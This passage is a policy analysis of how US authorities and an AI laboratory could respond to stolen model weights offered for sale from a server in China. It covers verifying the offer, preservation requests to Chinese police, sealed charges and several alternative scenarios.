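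The seller probably hasn't passed on any copies yet, because it is asking a high price for an exclusive sale and every extra copy would lower that price. The police therefore need to act before the first sale, which could take days to agree but only hours to deliver. The table shows how long comparable steps have taken in real cases, none of which involved model weights.

| Step | Time taken | Where the figure comes from |
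|---|---|---|
| Preserving a server in China for the FBI | Unknown | No published case |
| Answering an urgent foreign request about payments | 6 to 8 working days on average | China's financial intelligence centre, 2016 |
| Turning an American lead into arrests in China | Just over three months | Synthetic cannabinoid case, 2026 |
| Turning a Chinese police lead into arrests | About six months | Jilin fraud case, 2026 |
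| Checking a formal request before anyone acts on it | Up to five weeks | China's Ministry of Justice, 2012–16 |
| Getting an appeal court to enforce American subpoenas | 19 months | Three Chinese banks, 2017–19 |
| Taking a trade-secret case from opening to sentence in China | Under 9 months, or 28 months | Tian case; nanotube case |

In January, police in the Jilin case identified a gang that defrauded elderly people, and they began making arrests in July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026). The victims were Chinese and more than 6 billion yuan was at stake, so the police had strong reason to move quickly. The ministry also tends to publicise cases that end in arrests, and those that stall presumably take longer.

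Even six working days is usually eight calendar days, long enough to send the file 86 times over a gigabit line. Preservation is the only police step that could plausibly happen before the sale. Copying a disk takes hours, and officials need the rest of the time to decide.

### Is the offer genuine?

The laboratory needs to know whether the seller has the weights. In September 2026 the French company Mistral AI denied a new breach after someone offered its code for sale. Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, reported that the code closely resembled material leaked in May. Sellers also exaggerate. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes one who claimed that his hacking tool had made 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a figure the security firm Bitsight could not verify. Another reason for doubt is that no theft of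 this kind has been publicly confirmed before.

An FBI agent posing as a buyer could ask for 20 small blocks of the file, from positions the laboratory chose at random. If each block held a million weights, all 20 would arrive in under two seconds at 100 megabits per second. If the seller had only a fraction *f* of the file, the probability that he had all 20 blocks would be *f*²⁰. That is about 1% if he had 80% of the file, and about one in a million if he had half. The laboratory would compare the blocks with its own copy and reveal only the positions, which the agent could state as percentages of the file's length.

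The seller might offer a chat window instead, so that the buyer can see the model working. This proves little, because the window could be connected to the laboratory's own service through a stolen API key. The agent should type an unusual question into it and have the laboratory search its logs for the same words. If the logs contain them, the gang is selling access to the service, and the weights may be safe.

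A real buyer would also want proof, but a request for random blocks might make the seller suspect that the laboratory is involved. The agent could then lose contact with him, which is a good reason to send the preservation request before the test is finished.

### Whom to tell first

The laboratory should call the FBI within the first hour, and the FBI then has to decide whether to approach the hosting company in Hangzhou or the MPS. The hosting company could disconnect the server in minutes, but it might warn its customer or wipe both machines. The MPS could order the company to keep everything and find out who rented the servers, but the MPS would then learn where the weights are.

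In this case the FBI should take that risk, because customers can already use the model and it is only a few months ahead of the best models Chinese developers publish. If it were as dangerous as Mythos, the laboratory would do better to have the host erase the file first.

It is 10 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so the officers who normally deal with the FBI may be off duty. If none of them has confirmed the request within three hours, the laboratory should write to the host itself. It should ask the company to disconnect the server that holds the weights without wiping it, and to keep the records of both. Waiting longer makes little sense because the weights can be copied over a gigabit connection in 2.2 hours.

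A request through Interpol would reach the same ministry by a longer route, because Interpol's Beijing office is part of the MPS. China's funding of Interpol's annual anti-fraud campaign makes that route attractive, but Interpol would be more useful if a copy of the weights turned up in a third country.

The AI incident channel can wait until Monday, because it still isn't clear who would answer. The Korean journalist 최 reported in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의* that disagreements over scope and timing delayed the formal AI talks, and that the first exchange became part of trade negotiations, so an alert might reach trade officials first. The two sides have also had little time to form the habit that Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) call for in their commentary, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

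If the MPS is not going to help, the first sign will probably be an acknowledgement that doesn't name a local police bureau. The laboratory can also check remotely whether the server is online. If it is still online after 24 hours, the FBI should stop sending details and the laboratory should press the host to erase the weights.

### What to reveal about the model

The FBI's first message could describe only a hacked American company, a server address and the times of the transfer. This would give the Chinese state less reason to take an interest, but an officer on weekend duty might queue it with ordinary hacking complaints. Naming the model would show why the case is urgent. The advertisement already names it, so the FBI gains almost nothing by leaving it out once Chinese police have read the forum.

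The file's size is more sensitive because it reveals roughly how many weights the model has, which laboratories often keep secret. The host's traffic records will also show the size, but the FBI doesn't need to point it out. The laboratory can then send a single hash and hold back the hashes of the separate blocks until there is an edited copy to identify.

If Chinese police open a trade-secret case, the laboratory could describe its confidentiality agreements and access limits in general terms and leave out its network plans. It should worry if police move from asking about the person who rented the server to asking how engineers trained the model, or if the experts insist on a complete copy of the original weights for comparison.

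### Whether to charge publicly

The investigation that led to the Dubai raid of April 2026 is a useful model. FBI agents in San Diego opened it in 2025, according to dpa-AFX's *276 Arrested In Crackdown On Cryptocurrency Scam Centers* (2026). Bitcoinist's *Crypto Pig-Butchering Crackdown* (2026) reports that in March a grand jury indicted a fugitive and an alleged manager named Thet Min Nyi, and that charges against other suspects followed in April. Prosecutors unsealed the charges on April 29, a week after the arrests.

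Police have also caught suspects in other cases while they were travelling. Thai authorities caught two Chinese nationals, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie, in early 2026 on their way from Cambodia to Myanmar, according to The Hacker News' *Global Crackdown Arrests 276, Shuts 9 Crypto Scam Centers, Seizes $701M* (2026). The United States announced charges against them in April over a scam compound where they had allegedly worked.

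Prosecutors should therefore keep the charges against the gang sealed at first. Sealing protects the undercover agent and leaves a chance that the hacker from Chengdu will take a holiday in Thailand. It can't hide the investigation from the Chinese police, who will learn his name from the host's records. A reasonable limit would be six months, about as long as the Jilin police needed. If the weights appear on a public file-sharing network before then, prosecutors should unseal the charges at once, because there would be little left to protect and buyers would need a warning.

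Even in the first week, publicity would warn off buyers and let agents disrupt the market. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced the seizure of a Telegram channel and 503 websites, and the restraint of $700 million in cryptocurrency. But seizing the forum would end the undercover conversation, and the seller might move to a closed channel where the FBI has no account.

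The laboratory may have to disclose the theft publicly. A rule adopted in 2023 by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, requires a listed company to disclose a breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety. If the laboratory is listed, prosecutors should ask for the delay in the first few days.

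If the advertisement disappears without a sale, or the hacker suddenly cancels his servers, he has probably learned that someone is after him. Sealing would then be much less useful, although he might still travel if he thought only Chinese police were looking for him.

### What to offer in return

The easiest offer to make is help with a case that matters to the MPS, such as a lead on a fraud gang with Chinese victims. The FBI can provide it without asking another department, and it has some value to the police officers who would do the work. It may not be enough if those officers need permission from above. A political offer might persuade Beijing, but it would also show how badly Washington wanted the file back, and trade officials might refuse to make it.

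The two governments would have plenty to bargain over. Ng lists a $30 billion tariff reduction framework, Chinese purchases of American farm goods and the trade truce. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. These are worth far more than the arrest of two thieves, and a request tied to them could stall whenever the trade talks did.

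Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai says in Global Times' *“前所未有”！涉及中国，FBI局长最新表态* (2026) that police cooperation shrinks when Washington increases its pressure on China. The FBI can't control that pressure, but it can send its request before a new round of chip controls instead of a week after.

The bargaining is going wrong if the commerce ministry replies, or if Chinese officials bring up chips or ask the US to hand over a critic of their government. In that case, the FBI should withdraw the offer and leave the original request open.

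If everything goes well, Chinese police secure both servers that weekend and arrest the hacker within three to six months. China deports the American, who has no valid passport, and tries the hacker in Chengdu, perhaps two years later. But a buyer who paid on Saturday morning could have the complete file by Sunday, and none of this would get it back. The gang's records might at least identify him, since criminal AI services don't always protect their customers' data. Help Net Security reports that hackers breached one called WormGPT this year and exposed the emails, payment data and subscription details of roughly 19,000 users.

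### If the buyer is a Chinese AI company

Now suppose a consultant bought the file for an AI developer in Hangzhou. The FBI can still ask for the gang's servers, but a request to search the company would probably stop the MPS from helping with either request. The company would say it had trained its model itself. *FALC* (2026), a proposed framework for AI forensics, predicts that the main question in a model theft case will be whether the accused's model is stolen or was legitimately trained for a similar purpose. The company might also say it had only distilled the original model.

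Most Chinese developers publish their weights, which gives the laboratory an unusual advantage. If this company did, the laboratory could download the model and compare it with its own without help from China and without revealing anything. Further training would change the weights but would probably leave a resemblance that chance couldn't explain. If the company had only trained its own model on the stolen model's outputs, the comparison would show nothing, and prosecutors would need messages or payment records.

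A company may pay for the stolen weights through a bank. Cassella's *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* explains that a foreign bank that ignores a Patriot Act subpoena can lose its account with an American bank, and most foreign banks need such an account to handle dollar payments. But American departments treat these subpoenas as a last resort. In the North Korean case, the Justice Department waited nearly a year before going to court. Records that arrive after 19 months could support sanctions or a claim for damages, but by then the company would already have benefited from the model.

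Prosecutors have less reason for secrecy with the company, because it can't be arrested while travelling and publicity could lose it foreign customers. They could keep the hackers' charges sealed and publish the accusation against the company once they have proof. The complaint would also become part of the trade dispute, which Chinese police have little reason to get involved in. China IP Law Update's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) reports that the US trade office called China's intellectual-property reforms slow and is still monitoring the country under American trade law.

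### If a suspect also works for the MSS

On the fifth day, the FBI discovers that the hacker in Chengdu has a second job with a contractor for the MSS. Joint work against the scam compounds has been possible partly because the FBI doesn't think Beijing runs them. Andrew Bailey, the bureau's co-deputy director, said it had found no evidence that Chinese officials were directing the criminals and believed they were motivated by money, according to China National News' *"Chinese criminal enterprises" linked to "scam compounds throughout Southeast Asia and beyond"*. The FBI can no longer be confident that the same is true of the hacker.

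The MPS already has the server address by then, and withdrawing the request would reveal to Beijing what the FBI had found. The FBI should leave the request open and send nothing more about the hacker. It could still ask about the American in Shenzhen, though any answer might come from officials protecting his partner.

A public sale for $3 million suggests that the hacker is acting on their own, since an intelligence service would have little reason to advertise. But the FBI should assume that the MSS has a copy. That weakens one argument against asking Chinese police to seize the servers, because a seizure would then give the state little that it didn't already have. A seizure might still keep the weights from criminals, which Beijing could also want. Beijing could avoid embarrassment by calling the hacker an ordinary criminal, as it did over the OPM breach in 2015.

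The hacker's arrest would depend on a sealed indictment and a trip abroad, which took 20 months in Xu Zewei's case. If he stops travelling or hands in his passport soon after the FBI asks the MPS about him, the FBI should suspect that someone has warned him.

### If the victim is a Chinese laboratory

In this version, a seller in Seattle offers the unreleased weights of a model from a laboratory in Hangzhou. The file can be copied just as quickly, but most of the police steps are faster because the seller and his server are within reach of American courts. The FBI can make the host keep its records for 90 days, search the seller's home with a warrant and arrest him. American law also protects foreign companies' trade secrets, so prosecutors don't need a Chinese request to charge him.

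They do need the victim to come forward. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). He was talking about AI agents that misbehave, but a theft might embarrass a laboratory at least as much. The laboratory would also need official approval to give evidence to the FBI, so the MPS would probably have to send the evidence. Chinese investigators would need a formal request to get the seller's messages.

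The Chinese laboratory would worry that American agencies might keep its model, just as an American laboratory would worry that the MPS might keep its own. The FBI could let a Chinese technician watch it erase the seized copy after the trial, which would give American laboratories a precedent to cite. The FBI wouldn't hand over an American seller, but it could tell the MPS quickly about his arrest, which would help the FBI's next request.

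The case would be at risk if Beijing announced the theft before the MPS contacted the FBI, or if American officials delayed the search to study the model.

### Which steps hold

| Step | Original case | Chinese company buys | Suspect works for the MSS | Chinese laboratory is the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test random blocks of the file | Yes | Yes, and compare the company's published weights | Yes | Yes, with the Chinese laboratory checking |
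| Ask the host to disconnect the server and keep records | Yes, after three hours | Yes, for the gang's servers | Yes, but it may warn the thief | Yes, under American law |
| Ask the MPS to preserve the servers | Yes, at once | Yes, but not the company's | Leave an earlier request open | No need if the servers are American |
| Give the MPS more about the suspects | Yes, for the American | Only about the gang | Not about the hacker | The MPS shares what it knows with the FBI |
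| Make a formal request for evidence | Yes, but don't rely on it | Probably refused, so try bank records | Probably refused | China makes the request |
| Keep charges sealed | For up to six months | For the gang only | Until he travels | Until the arrest |
| Offer help with a Chinese case | Yes | Unlikely to be enough | Unlikely to be enough | The FBI's work on the case is the offer |
| Rely on a Chinese prosecution | For the hacker | For the gang at most | No | No, the trial is American |
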